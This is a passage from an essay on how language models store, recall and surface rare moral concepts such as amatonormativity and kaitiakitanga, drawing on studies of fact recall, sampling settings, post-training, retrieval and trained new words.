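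This probably understates what the model had stored, because jeans are a sensible guess for a neighbour from almost anywhere, and a model may have information about a garment that it doesn't mention unprompted. The substitutions are more informative. The model sometimes gave a general item, such as a robe instead of the more specific kimono, or an item from a better-documented culture, such as a kimono for a Korean neighbour. With moral concepts, the equivalent mistakes would be to explain kaitiakitanga as ordinary stewardship or to credit a small group's idea to a larger one.

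### Which parts of a concept frequency probably governs

No published study seems to have measured how often a niche moral term must appear before a model learns it. Research on models and sexual minorities tends to address other questions. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (Ostrow and Lopez, 2025), for example, examines how models portray these groups, but not whether the models know the groups' own concepts. Any answer therefore has to combine the evidence on facts, rare words and cultural items.

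How well a model learns a concept's name, origin and precise boundaries probably depends on how often they appear in the corpus, because it can learn them only from texts that state them or show them in use. How well it learns the general idea depends more on how often people express that idea, in any words, than on how often the name occurs.

Concepts differ in how much a model can learn about them without seeing their names often. Kerista's members got "compersion" from an alphabet board, so the word's form is a poor guide to its meaning. A model that relied on the form might guess something close to "compassion". But people can easily describe being glad that a partner loves someone else without using the word, so the model may have the idea without the name. For "kaitiakitanga", a model that knows some Māori can work out "guardianship" from the word's parts, but not the role of ancestral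 ties.

When a concept is rare in its training data, a model may give a plausible definition that misstates what the concept covers or where it comes from. A user who has never heard of the concept would have trouble noticing the error.

Researchers could test this account by adding invented moral words to a pretraining corpus at different frequencies. Half the words would have forms that suggest their meaning, like "amatonormativity", and half would have arbitrary forms. Researchers would need to score questions about each word's general idea, its boundaries and its coiner separately. If the account is right, models should learn the general idea of the suggestive words after the fewest exposures, but should need about as many exposures to learn who coined those words as to learn who coined the arbitrary ones.

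## Why a stored concept may appear only when prompted for

A model that has learned what "amatonormativity" means may still never mention it when a man who shares a house with his oldest friend describes his life. Storing a concept doesn't guarantee that the model will produce it when it would help. Similarly, someone with a word on the tip of their tongue knows it, and may even know its first letter, but can't say it.

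### What models store and what they can produce

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured the storage and production of facts separately. It tested 13 models from OpenAI and Google on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles. One was that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

The researchers count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in a context like the one in which it probably learned it. They gave the model the article's text up to just before the answer, typically about 100 words, and had it finish the sentence. In a second version, they replaced the last sentence with a question. They collected eight responses to each version.

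To test recall, they took the article away and asked four questions. Two ran in the article's direction (where did Oasis play its first gig?) and two in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). If g(q) is the share of correct responses to question q, then

- the model encodes the fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding tasks;
- the model can recall the fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions.

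The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33 percent when they had to answer immediately. With "thinking", in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, they still failed to recall 11 to 12 percent. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may do better.

Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because recall requires four successes out of four, while encoding requires only one out of two. A model with an independent 92 percent chance of passing each recall question would pass all four only 72 percent of the time. But GPT-5 failed the questions in the article's direction for 17 percent of the facts it had encoded, so a large part of the gap is real.

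Calderon and colleagues found that rare facts were the hardest to recall. They compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 percent of the rare facts and 99.5 percent of the popular ones. Without thinking, however, it recalled only 63.3 percent of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6 percent of the popular ones. In other models the recall gap often exceeded 25 percentage points. Some failures that researchers have attributed to frequency thresholds may therefore be failures of recall.

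Increasing model size improved storage more than recall. As Google's Gemma 3 models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts they had not encoded fell from 85 to 23 percent, and recall failures made up a growing part of their errors.

Thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that models trained to think had encoded but couldn't recall directly. It recovered only 5 to 20 percent of the facts they had not encoded, which suggests that thinking mostly helps a model reach what it has stored. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20 points to the recall of rare facts and 11 to that of popular ones. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that thinking brings out answers to simple factual questions that are otherwise almost unreachable. But when a model made up facts while thinking, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

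Models don't always recall facts as well as they can. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four models that already think before answering and found that they still recalled facts better when the prompt told them to think step by step.

The figure of 95 to 98 percent probably doesn't carry over to niche moral concepts. Developers favour Wikipedia as a training source, and even a little-read article explains its subject in orderly prose. A concept that exists only in forum posts is much less likely to be stored. If such concepts follow the pattern for rare facts, the ones that models do store will also be among the hardest to recall.

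### From an experience to a word

To ask "What does amatonormativity mean?" or look the term up in a glossary, a person must already have the word. Someone who lacks it has to start from an experience and hope to find the word.

GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of its encoded facts when the question followed the article's direction and 74 percent when it ran in reverse. When the model used thinking, the gap shrank from nine points to two. Models could also recognize answers they had trouble producing. When Calderon and colleagues offered multiple-choice answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine of them.

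A gap of nine points is modest, and it may be smaller for moral concepts. Authors who coin a word often describe the idea before naming it, so a corpus is likely to contain the name and the description in both orders.

A bigger difficulty is that people who lack a concept don't describe it the way a quiz question does. Only one famous band fits the question about the Boardwalk, but the man's story about Sunday lunch with his family fits several concepts, and the common ones fit well enough for a model to give a sensible answer using only those. Calderon and colleagues found that rewording a question made no significant difference to recall, but their rewordings still asked for the same fact, whereas a story about lunch may share no important words with Brake's definition.

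Here are four prompts the man might write, ordered by how much of the concept each already contains. The last column is illustrative and does not show actual chatbot output.

| Prompt | What he already has | A plausible answer |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm fifty, I live with my best friend and I'm happy. How do I get my family to stop asking when I'll settle down?" | An annoyance | Advice on setting boundaries |
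| "Why do people act as if my life hasn't started because I'm single?" | A pattern | Social pressure to marry, stigma against single people |
| "Is there a word for assuming that everyone wants a romantic partner and that friendships matter less?" | Most of the idea | Amatonormativity |
| "What does amatonormativity mean?" | The word | A version of Brake's definition |

He probably wouldn't get the word until the third prompt, which he can write only if he has already worked out most of Brake's idea himself. The word would still be useful, because he could look up her book or find other people who use it. Lin Farley's group similarly needed a name before it could hold a speak-out. But according to the optimistic argument, a model would give him the idea as well as the name, and to do that it has to do well on the first two prompts.

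In the first prompt, he also doesn't ask for a concept. He wants his family to stop, and advice on boundaries may be what he needs. A model could have the concept of amatonormativity available and still leave it out because other advice is more practical.

### Getting a name from a description

A reverse dictionary takes a description and returns a word, so tests of this task come closest to what the man needs. Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Multi-channel Reverse Dictionary Model* that earlier reverse dictionaries struggled with descriptions that varied a lot and with rare target words, and they built a system to reduce both problems. A niche moral concept poses both problems, because its name is rare and each person describes the experience differently.

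Language models can name a concept from its description after seeing a few examples. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2024) gave them descriptions such as "a small very thin pancake" (answer: "crepe"). The paper calls its combination of concrete nouns and highly informative descriptions a favourable case. The man's third prompt is fairly close to that case, but his first two are not.

A model may also get partway from a description to a name. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, gave three small models descriptions of 200 concrete things and examined the numbers they computed as they were about to name each one. These numbers resembled those for the right name more than expected if the models had only matched surface wording. Copying them into a prompt without an informative description also made the right name more likely. Results were mixed for cases where a model could not produce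 a name but could pick out its description from four options, and in these cases one method of reading the name from the numbers did little better than chance.

Other evidence suggests that models often go wrong at the start of an answer. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in a second paper, *On the Tip of the Tongue*, asked 16 open models factual questions, then gave them the first token of the right answer and let them continue. They left out single-token answers, since the hint would have given them away. The hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. Giving a random first token instead made every model less accurate.

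The first token of an answer both prompts recall and narrows the options. "Flo" rules out most cities, for instance, so a model might guess "Florence" from it. Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct starts with wrong starts that were of the same type and equally likely beforehand. The models continued the correct ones more confidently. But they rarely found the right start by themselves, even when the researchers had them try many possible first characters, because they ranked their own wrong answers higher.

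The hint also worked better when the model had ranked the right first token higher. It fixed about two-thirds of the errors in which that token had been the model's second to fifth choice, but under a third of those in which it ranked below the top thousand. An answer to the man that opens with "It sounds as if you're lonely" will probably go on to discuss loneliness. To name Brake's concept instead, the model may have to produce a word fragment such as "am" when many ordinary phrases are more likely.

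According to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue track* (2026), people who can't name what they are looking for write long search requests that mix details of the thing with memories of where they came across it. These requests also contain doubts and false memories, which search engines handle badly. *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation Powered Multi-Stage Hybrid Re-Ranking for Tip-of-the-Tongue Known-Item Retrieval* (2026) reports that requests for half-remembered books in one collection average 156 words, while queries in standard search tests average 7 to 20.

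Language models can at least take in a long, rambling description. But Wendy Sanford, who blamed herself for her depression after her son's birth, had no reason to think there was a concept to look for. Someone looking for a half-remembered book, by contrast, knows that it exists and would probably recognize the title.

### A concept that appears once in 500 answers

A chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt because its software picks each token partly at random, using the model's probabilities. Suppose that a share p of its answers to some prompt mention a certain concept. The chance that the concept appears at least once in n separate answers is

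1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a concept has a 0.2 percent chance of appearing in each answer to a prompt, it appears at least once in 100 answers 18 percent of the time, and at least once in 1,000 answers 86 percent of the time. A researcher who collects 1,000 answers would probably conclude that the model has the concept. Users who ask once each have a 1 in 500 chance of seeing it, and those who don't see it wouldn't know that they had missed anything.

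Developers often make rare answers even rarer with a setting called temperature, T. The software raises the probability of each option to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and lower values make the most likely option even more likely.

To see how strong the effect is, suppose the whole answer depends on one choice between a common idea, with a probability of 99.8 percent, and the rare concept, with 0.2 percent. At T = 0.5, the concept's probability becomes

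0.002² / (0.002² + 0.998²) ≈ 0.000004, or 0.0004 percent.

| Temperature | Chance per answer | At least once in 100 answers | At least once in 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.7 | 0.014% | 1.4% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0.0004% | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| Close to 0 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |

The concept's probability drops less if several common ideas share the remaining probability. With ten equally likely common ideas, the concept would have a 0.004 percent chance of appearing in each answer at a sampling temperature of 0.5, ten times its chance with only one common idea.

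Another common setting, top-p, discards unlikely options. With a top-p of 0.9, the software keeps only the most likely options that together reach 90 percent. In the choice above, it would always discard the rare concept, however many answers it generated. The concept could still appear if the model reached it through several more likely steps. Three choices with a probability of 12.6 percent each also multiply to 0.2 percent, but each could be likely enough to be kept.

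*Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* argues that settings that favor likely tokens keep much of the unconventional knowledge that models encode out of their answers. These settings suit questions with one correct answer, where an unlikely option is usually a mistake. The paper proposes another way of picking tokens, meant to keep producing new ideas, but ordinary chatbot users usually can't change how tokens are picked.

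### How post-training narrows the default answer

Post-training partly determines the probabilities that these settings act on, and it often uses feedback from people who compare answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that these people systematically favour familiar text, and that this is a major reason why post-trained models give less varied answers.

Even a slight preference can have a large effect. In a standard form of post-training, the ideal result gives an answer y to a prompt x a probability proportional to

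P(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)),

where P is the model's probability before this training, r is the reward for the answer, and β sets how strongly the training pushes towards higher rewards. Suppose the model mentions a concept in 5 percent of its answers before training, and β times the reward advantage of the more familiar answers is 3. The odds of mentioning the concept then fall by a factor of e³, or about 20, which leaves it in 0.26 percent of answers.

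In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) followed the narrowing as it happened. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable options that reflect opposite values, such as individual choice and loyalty to a group. For each of six such pairs of values, they trained one copy of a model towards one side and another copy towards the other. They did this with three models.

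In the main experiment, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the training data. With more training, they got worse at choosing the other side when the prompt told them to. In most of these failures, the models could no longer identify which option matched the requested value. Less often, they could still identify the matching option but did not choose it. Training them only to recognize which option expressed which value restored much of the lost ability and left their default answers mostly unchanged.

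The results show that a model's default answers can become less varied well before it loses the ability to give others. A chatbot that never mentions amatonormativity unprompted may still discuss it well when asked. The training was deliberately one-sided, though, so the results don't describe the chatbots people use.

Asking a different chatbot may not help much, because different models can give similar answers to the same question. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended questions and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity among a model's answers to the same question was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. For pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

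These scores make the answers look more alike than they are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that two answers to the same question typically score about 0.7 even if they express different ideas, and that 20 to 32 percent of such pairs score above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues found higher similarity than this, but neither study compared the answers with human ones, which might be nearly as similar to each other.

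Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the best-known example from the earlier study, in which models wrote metaphors about time. Of 750 answers from 15 models, 80.5 percent compared time to a river. The answers contained 36 other comparisons, most of them rare. Of the 37 comparisons, 26 appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. The models could produce the rare comparisons, but mostly did so when they listed several metaphors.

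Rewording the prompt made the most common idea less dominant but did not clearly add new ones. The researchers tried several versions across 12 topics, including one that told the model to think of what most models would write and then do something else. Among answers that could be sorted by idea, the most effective versions cut the most common idea's share from 48 percent to about 34 percent. The effective number of ideas, which counts common ideas more heavily than rare ones, rose from 3.3 to about 4, but this could be due to chance.

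Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, is to ask the model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, and the probability of each. This may work mainly because it produces a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions with many possible answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93 percent of the possibilities when given the plain request and 87 percent when also asked for probabilities. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 92 and 94 percent. The original wording of verbalized sampling did worse than the plain request for both models, at 78 percent for GPT-4o and 89 percent for Llama.

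The man could use this result without knowing any technical terms. If he asks for ten ways of understanding how his family treats him, the model can't fill all ten with loneliness and boundaries. But the right concept must be likely enough to appear among the ten, and he must recognize that it fits.

*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found, however, that simple changes to prompts and settings did not restore enough variety in book reviews and computer code. It attributes the lack of variety to post-training.

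### Who goes without the concept

If a chatbot explains a concept mainly to people who can name it or nearly define it, it gives the least help to the people who need the concept most. This may be a case of what Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, call "hermeneutical access injustice", in which generative AI gives people unequal access to information and knowledge because of who they are. One of their examples is a study in which GPT-3.5 gave lower death tolls for an airstrike on alleged Kurdish fighters when asked in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language.

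A model that responds to the user's wording need not discriminate by identity, since it would give a rich man and a poor man the same answer to the same vague prompt. To call the result an access injustice, one also has to show that people lack the words because of their social position. They often do. A philosophy student can type "amatonormativity" into a chatbot because the word was in her assigned reading, while a teenager with no one to talk to about not wanting romance can't. But Sanford was upper-class, and she lacked the term "postpartum depression" because of her social circle. Lacking it was bad for her whether or not her case counts as an injustice in Kay and colleagues' sense.

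In *Surfacing and Applying Meaning*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied how LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan come by such words and what a chatbot could add. They interviewed ten people, held design workshops with eight and had eleven others try the resulting chatbot. One woman had noticed affectionate feelings for female classmates as early as elementary school but had no vocabulary for them until she found lesbian communities online. People there sorted lesbians into types and asked newcomers which type they were. She learned the words from being asked this, which no one around her had done.

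An asexual participant, by contrast, had the words but almost never found supportive comments outside asexual communities, and was tired of explaining themselves to people who wouldn't listen. A chatbot that discussed asexuality only when users asked about it would not have reached those people either.

People in the workshops wanted to describe an encounter in their own words and have a chatbot suggest terms, groups or theories that might explain it. The researchers built Queerbot with this in mind. It ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and could look up articles, community resources and personal stories, many of which participants had contributed. When one participant discussed an unpleasant encounter, Queerbot brought up "misogyny", which the participant had not mentioned. The participant said this gave them an issue to explore and helped them reflect on their own position.

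This is a small example of what the optimist hopes for, but it provides little evidence about recall. "Misogyny" is a common word, and the chatbot had a library to draw on, so the suggestion may not have come from the model's parameters. The study didn't compare Queerbot with an ordinary chatbot. The testers were volunteers aged 19 to 31 who already identified as LGBTQ+, so most probably knew more of the relevant vocabulary than the people who would benefit most.

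Some participants also had reservations about being given words. They found that labels could not capture who they were and preferred the longer descriptions Queerbot wrote about them. One warned that people still unsure of their identity can't realistically be expected to check what a chatbot tells them.

### Telling a model to offer concepts unasked

Many chatbots have a system prompt, a text from the developer that comes before every conversation. Developers could use it to instruct the model to consider whether some community has a concept for what a user describes, and to mention the concept even if few people know it. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that companies can change prompts in this way without any effort from users. Kay and colleagues likewise suggest that chatbots could offer people other interpretations of their experiences, stories from history, or similar experiences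 that other users have agreed to share.

Such an instruction is a good reply to the complaint that users must already know what to ask for, because it makes even the man's first prompt a request to look for a concept. A model that thinks before answering could list candidates and compare each with what he wrote, and the multiple-choice results suggest that models are better at picking out an answer than at producing it. The instruction would work less well on a model whose post-training had damaged its ability to recognize unfamiliar views, as in Dierking and colleagues' experiment. It might also conflict with the developer's other aims, such as Anthropic's preference for neutral terms on political and social topics.

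The harder problem is deciding when a concept fits. Suppose amatonormativity best explains the complaints of 5 percent of the people who tell a chatbot they feel pressure to find a partner. If the model mentions the concept to 90 percent of that group and to 10 percent of the rest, it will fit only about a third of the people who hear about it (0.045 out of 0.14). The others may be complaining because they are lonely or because their parents worry about everything.

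A wrong suggestion does little harm if the chatbot offers it as one possibility and explains how it differs from the alternatives. The man can read two sentences about Brake and decide that she isn't describing him. It could do much more harm if the chatbot sounds certain and the user is a frightened sixteen-year-old. Developers therefore have some reason to keep the default cautious, though this also keeps the concept from people like Sanford.

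An instruction to offer little-known concepts could also lead a model to invent them. Gekhman and colleagues' finding about made-up facts suggests that a model reasoning towards an obscure term may go through several false steps and produce a word that no community uses. The user couldn't tell from the answer alone, so it would be better for the model to look the term up before offering it.

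## Supplying rare concepts through the prompt or a search

A model can use a concept it never learned if the prompt contains an explanation of it. The user can type in a definition, or a search can fetch a page that contains one. Developers can also train a single new word to stand for the concept and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

### A definition in the prompt

Suppose the man who shares a house with his oldest friend pastes Brake's definition of amatonormativity into a chatbot and asks whether it fits his family. Each token of the answer depends on the whole prompt, so the definition can shape the answer even if the term never appeared in the corpus. The model only needs to have learned the ordinary words in the definition.

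What a model learned in training can still keep it from using information in the prompt. Gottesman and colleagues gave their one-billion-parameter model prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is" and checked whether it continued with "Rome". The model used the replacement answer most often when the subject and its original answer had appeared together in only 1 to 10 training steps, and less often when they had appeared together in 100 or more. It was also more likely to use a replacement answer that it had rarely seen with the subject.

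This is encouraging for rare concepts, because a model that has learned little about compersion has little that could override a definition it is given. A definition of kaitiakitanga will probably have less effect if the model already links the word firmly with "stewardship". The test was easy, though, since the model only had to repeat a word it had just read.

*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) studied a similar conflict in larger models, using facts that changed after the models' training data ended. On 50 claims about sport, Google's gemma-4-31b endorsed the outdated version 14 times when it had to find the right page among search results, and never when the page was in the prompt. The smaller qwen3-8b improved less, from 16 errors to 8.

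The researchers also examined the models' internal processing of a prompt containing both an old claim about a player's club and an up-to-date page. A model computes its next token in a series of stages called layers, and researchers can estimate which answer is ahead after each one. When qwen3-8b got the club wrong, the new club was often ahead at first, but the old one overtook it in the final layers.

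### How retrieval works

With retrieval, the user doesn't have to find and paste the text. The model, or a program in front of it, turns the user's message into a search query. A search system scores the documents in its index against the query and returns the few that match best. The software copies passages from them into the prompt, and the model writes its answer from the whole prompt. Developers often add an instruction on how to treat the passages. *NORMCRAFT* (2026), for example, warns the model that statements about a culture may concern a different country or group, and instructs it to use only those that fit.

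Term matching, one of the two main ways search systems score documents, looks for the words of the query and gives each a weight of roughly ln(N/n), where N is the number of documents in the index and n is the number that contain the word. In an index of a million documents, a word found in half of them has a weight of about 0.7, while a word found in ten has a weight of about 11.5. Once a query includes "amatonormativity", the word's rarity makes the right page easier to find, whereas in training it made the word harder for the model to learn.

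The other way is to turn the query and each passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and compare the lists. This can match the man's complaint to a passage by Brake even if the two share no important words. But a model has to learn to produce the embeddings, so rare words cause trouble again. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RPDR*, compared both methods on questions about things with Wikipedia pages. These are the shares of questions for which the answer appeared in the ten best passages:

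| Search method | Rarest subjects | Common subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Term matching (BM25) | 62.6% | 53.8% |
| Embeddings (Contriever) | 52.3% | 80.0% |
| Embeddings (NV-Embed) | 55.0% | 89.9% |
| Contriever after extra training on rare subjects | 74.5% | 81.3% |

When asked where Pope John XIX was born, the original Contriever returned a passage about John X of Antioch. A system that makes this mistake might also confuse amatonormativity with heteronormativity.

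Better search improved answers, mostly about rare subjects. GPT-3.5, an older model, correctly answered 23 percent of the questions about the rarest subjects without search and 41 percent with passages from the retrained system. For common subjects, its accuracy rose only from 50 to 52 percent.

Newer models do very well when given the right text. In *CORTEX* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered 47 percent of one set of difficult questions from memory and 96 percent when given the two documents containing the answer. Walters and colleagues ran an even clearer test, using facts too recent for the models to have learned. Search raised the models' accuracy in checking claims about these facts by 27 to 42 percentage points.

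### One new word in an unchanged model

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and models have different concepts and need new words to communicate them. Their method adds a word w to a model's vocabulary. Like every token, w has an embedding, E_w, the list of numbers the model starts from when it reads the word. The training data consists of prompts x that contain w, each with a preferred answer y⁺ that shows the concept and a rejected answer y⁻ that doesn't. Training then looks for

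min over E_w of the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻),

where L is a penalty that falls as the model comes to favour the preferred answer. Everything else in the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt leaves out the new word.

One experiment replaced "ensure" with a new word in requests for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. Google's Gemma never met these limits with the ordinary word but often did with the new one. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20 percent chance of including a randomly chosen target. Another new word, which stood for variety, made the guesses much more varied.

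*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) compares trained words with written descriptions. The researchers trained a word for each of seven simple concepts, such as flattery and short answers, and measured how far each word moved the model from its usual behaviour toward the training examples. On average, the trained words closed 92 percent of that gap. The researchers also asked the model what each word meant, had a stronger model summarize its replies, and put the summary in the prompt in place of the word. These descriptions closed 83 percent of the gap, while the model's most common one-word synonyms closed only 25 percent.

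If moral concepts behave similarly, a good paragraph about kaitiakitanga should work nearly as well as a specially trained word, and much better than "guardianship" alone. Training might be more useful for a concept that people can demonstrate but struggle to define. One trained word stood for answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability, a quality that is hard to describe. The smaller model produced such answers 67 percent of the time with the trained word and 28 percent with five examples in the prompt. Members of a forum who can't define a good partner could perhaps choose one answer from each of several pairs instead.

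Neither paper tested this with a community's moral concept, and the word might take on a meaning the community didn't intend. When Hewitt and colleagues asked the model for synonyms of their word for single-sentence answers, its suggestions included "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut the model's replies from about 43 sentences to 16, though no English speaker would use the word that way.

The method is also not very useful for teaching people. Users have to include the word in their prompts, and in this version the model can't produce it in an answer. A trained word could help a chatbot respond in keeping with a concept, but the man still wouldn't learn its name.

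### What retrieval changes in the optimistic argument

With retrieval, a model can look up niche concepts instead of having to retain them from its corpus, and one good page may be enough. The frequency threshold then matters much less for a concept that someone has already named. Retrieval also lets a community change its definition of a concept without waiting for a new model, and it can credit the source.

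The sources that models credit don't always support their answers. In Walters and colleagues' study, when models gave outdated answers to questions that asked for a source, 27 of 33 citations were to pages that contradicted the answer. Many models also answered from the short extracts in the search results without opening any page. For a moral concept, such an extract might contain only part of the definition.

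The bigger problem is that someone has to think of the query, and people who lack a concept usually can't name it. A model can write the query for them, but its searches depend on what it already knows. According to *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), more than half of the queries that AI search agents wrote came from their own guesses rather than from anything they had found. On questions about obscure recent events, the agents scored 25 to 40 points lower than on an older test whose answers they could often guess. A model that has never learned about amatonormativity may search for advice on pushy relatives instead and get plenty of results that don't mention the concept.

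Embedding search might still reach Brake from a description, but it consistently misses some things. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) paired Wikipedia subjects with related ones, such as a particular church with Romanesque architecture, and checked whether a search for the related subject ranked the original one among the top 50 of 800 candidates. Contriever did so about 11 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent by chance. Other systems did better, but all of them consistently missed some subjects. Adding background text to documents about hard-to-find subjects improved search on three sets of test questions. A community could similarly add to each entry in its glossary the complaints that newcomers bring.

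Developers could also avoid the query by putting a whole glossary in the prompt. A thousand definitions of 150 tokens each come to 150,000 tokens, which leading models can accept. The model would only need to recognize which concept fits, which is usually easier than recalling it. However, Taghavi and colleagues point out that long prompts can make models worse at using the relevant part. Someone would also have to choose the thousand concepts.

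### What a search brings back

Ordinary search engines rank pages partly by how many other sites link to them, which disadvantages small communities. AI search seems to disadvantage them less. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Grossman, Smith and colleagues sent 11,500 queries to three Google services. The top source came from one of the thousand most popular websites for 53 percent of queries in ordinary search, 40 percent in the AI summaries that Google shows above its results, and 33 percent in Gemini.

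AI search doesn't necessarily bring in tiny sites. In *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025), 81 to 86 percent of the sites that AI search engines cited were among the million most popular, compared with 89 percent for ordinary search. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found that AI search engines relied on a few shared sources for little-known consumer products. If they do the same for rare concepts, one website's account of compersion could reach almost everyone who asks them about it.

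That website may not be the community's own, or even written by a person. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) classified 28 percent of the sources cited by Microsoft's Copilot as AI-generated. A model that looks up an obscure word could find a definition that another model generated and that may be wrong.

Results also depend heavily on the search engine, and a bad one can be worse than no search. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on questions about fast-changing subjects. The model scored 49 percent without search, 70 percent with OpenAI's own search tool and 36 percent with another.

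Search has given mixed results in tests of cultural knowledge, the closest available substitute for tests of niche moral concepts. In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025), search raised Gemini's accuracy on everyday questions about Ethiopia from 60 to 74 percent. But it also made Gemini more likely to guess someone's nationality from a stereotype, and people from the ten countries in the study did not rate the stories it wrote with search as more culturally informed. In *MSQA* (2026), search raised two models' scores on questions from many cultures by only 4 to 5 points and did not improve a third model's score, partly because local sources were poorly indexed.

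Search can't find what nobody has published, including things a community considers too obvious to write down. *CARE* (2025) found that pages from Google's top ten results often failed to answer cultural questions directly. The paper suggests that people seldom state their own culture's common sense in their own language.

### Glossaries and archives that communities control

Communities have made reference works that could fill some of these gaps. The Homosaurus is a vocabulary of LGBTQ+ terms that libraries and archives use to catalogue their collections. It links broader, narrower and related terms, which could help a search system get from a common word to a less familiar one. Its editors publish it under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone share it unchanged, with credit, for non-commercial purposes. A company would probably need permission to build an adapted version into a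 paid chatbot, although copyright protects the wording of an entry and not the concept.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has an archive of recordings of Māori speakers and has built speech recognition software that can transcribe them. With transcripts, people could search some of what elders have only ever said aloud. Te Hiku applies kaitiakitanga (guardianship) to the data. Its licence grants access only to organizations that agree to respect Māori values, stay within the consent people gave and pass any benefits back to Māori (Karen Hao, *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People*, 2022).

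A community might be happy for chatbots to look up its glossary and credit it, but not want developers to train models on it. Google's main setting for websites doesn't offer that choice. As Grossman and colleagues explain, a site that blocks the Google-Extended crawler opts out of both training future Gemini models and being a source for Gemini's answers. They found 21 popular publishers, including the BBC and Reuters, that Gemini never cited, and all of them blocked Google-Extended.

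## Understanding and judging a community's concept, as against defining it

A chatbot can give Brake's definition of amatonormativity, from memory or from a glossary, and still misjudge the man's family. His sister may keep asking about girlfriends because she thinks a friend can't matter as much as a wife, or because he told her last year that he was lonely. Only the first reason is amatonormativity, and the definition doesn't include a way to find out which reason she has.

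Teachers often accept a good definition as a sign that a student can use the concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that this is a poor test for models. A person who believes that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a short exam will reveal the mistake. A model may misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, and an exam designed for people may not reveal that.

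"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were right 94 percent of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, they still misclassified more than a quarter of the examples, where guessing would get half wrong. They also failed about 40 percent of the time when asked to produce or edit an example. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then recognized that they didn't rhyme.

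Newer models are probably much better at rhyming, and none of these was a moral concept. The study also assumes that people who can define a concept can use it, which isn't always true.

### Applying a thick concept from outside

Philosophers have a separate reason to expect trouble with moral concepts, which is that many of them both describe and evaluate. Bernard Williams called such concepts "thick" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). To call someone cruel is to condemn them and also to say something fairly specific about what they did. "Wrong" is thin by comparison, because to call an act wrong is to condemn it without describing it much. "Amatonormativity" is thick, and "compersion" arguably is too.

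John McDowell argued in 1981 that a complete outsider could not learn to apply such a concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out his argument roughly as follows. Suppose a concept E consists of a neutral description D, which fits exactly the cases E fits, and an attitude towards those cases. Then someone with no idea why people care about E could learn D and apply E correctly to new cases. But nobody could do that, so E doesn't divide into D and an attitude.

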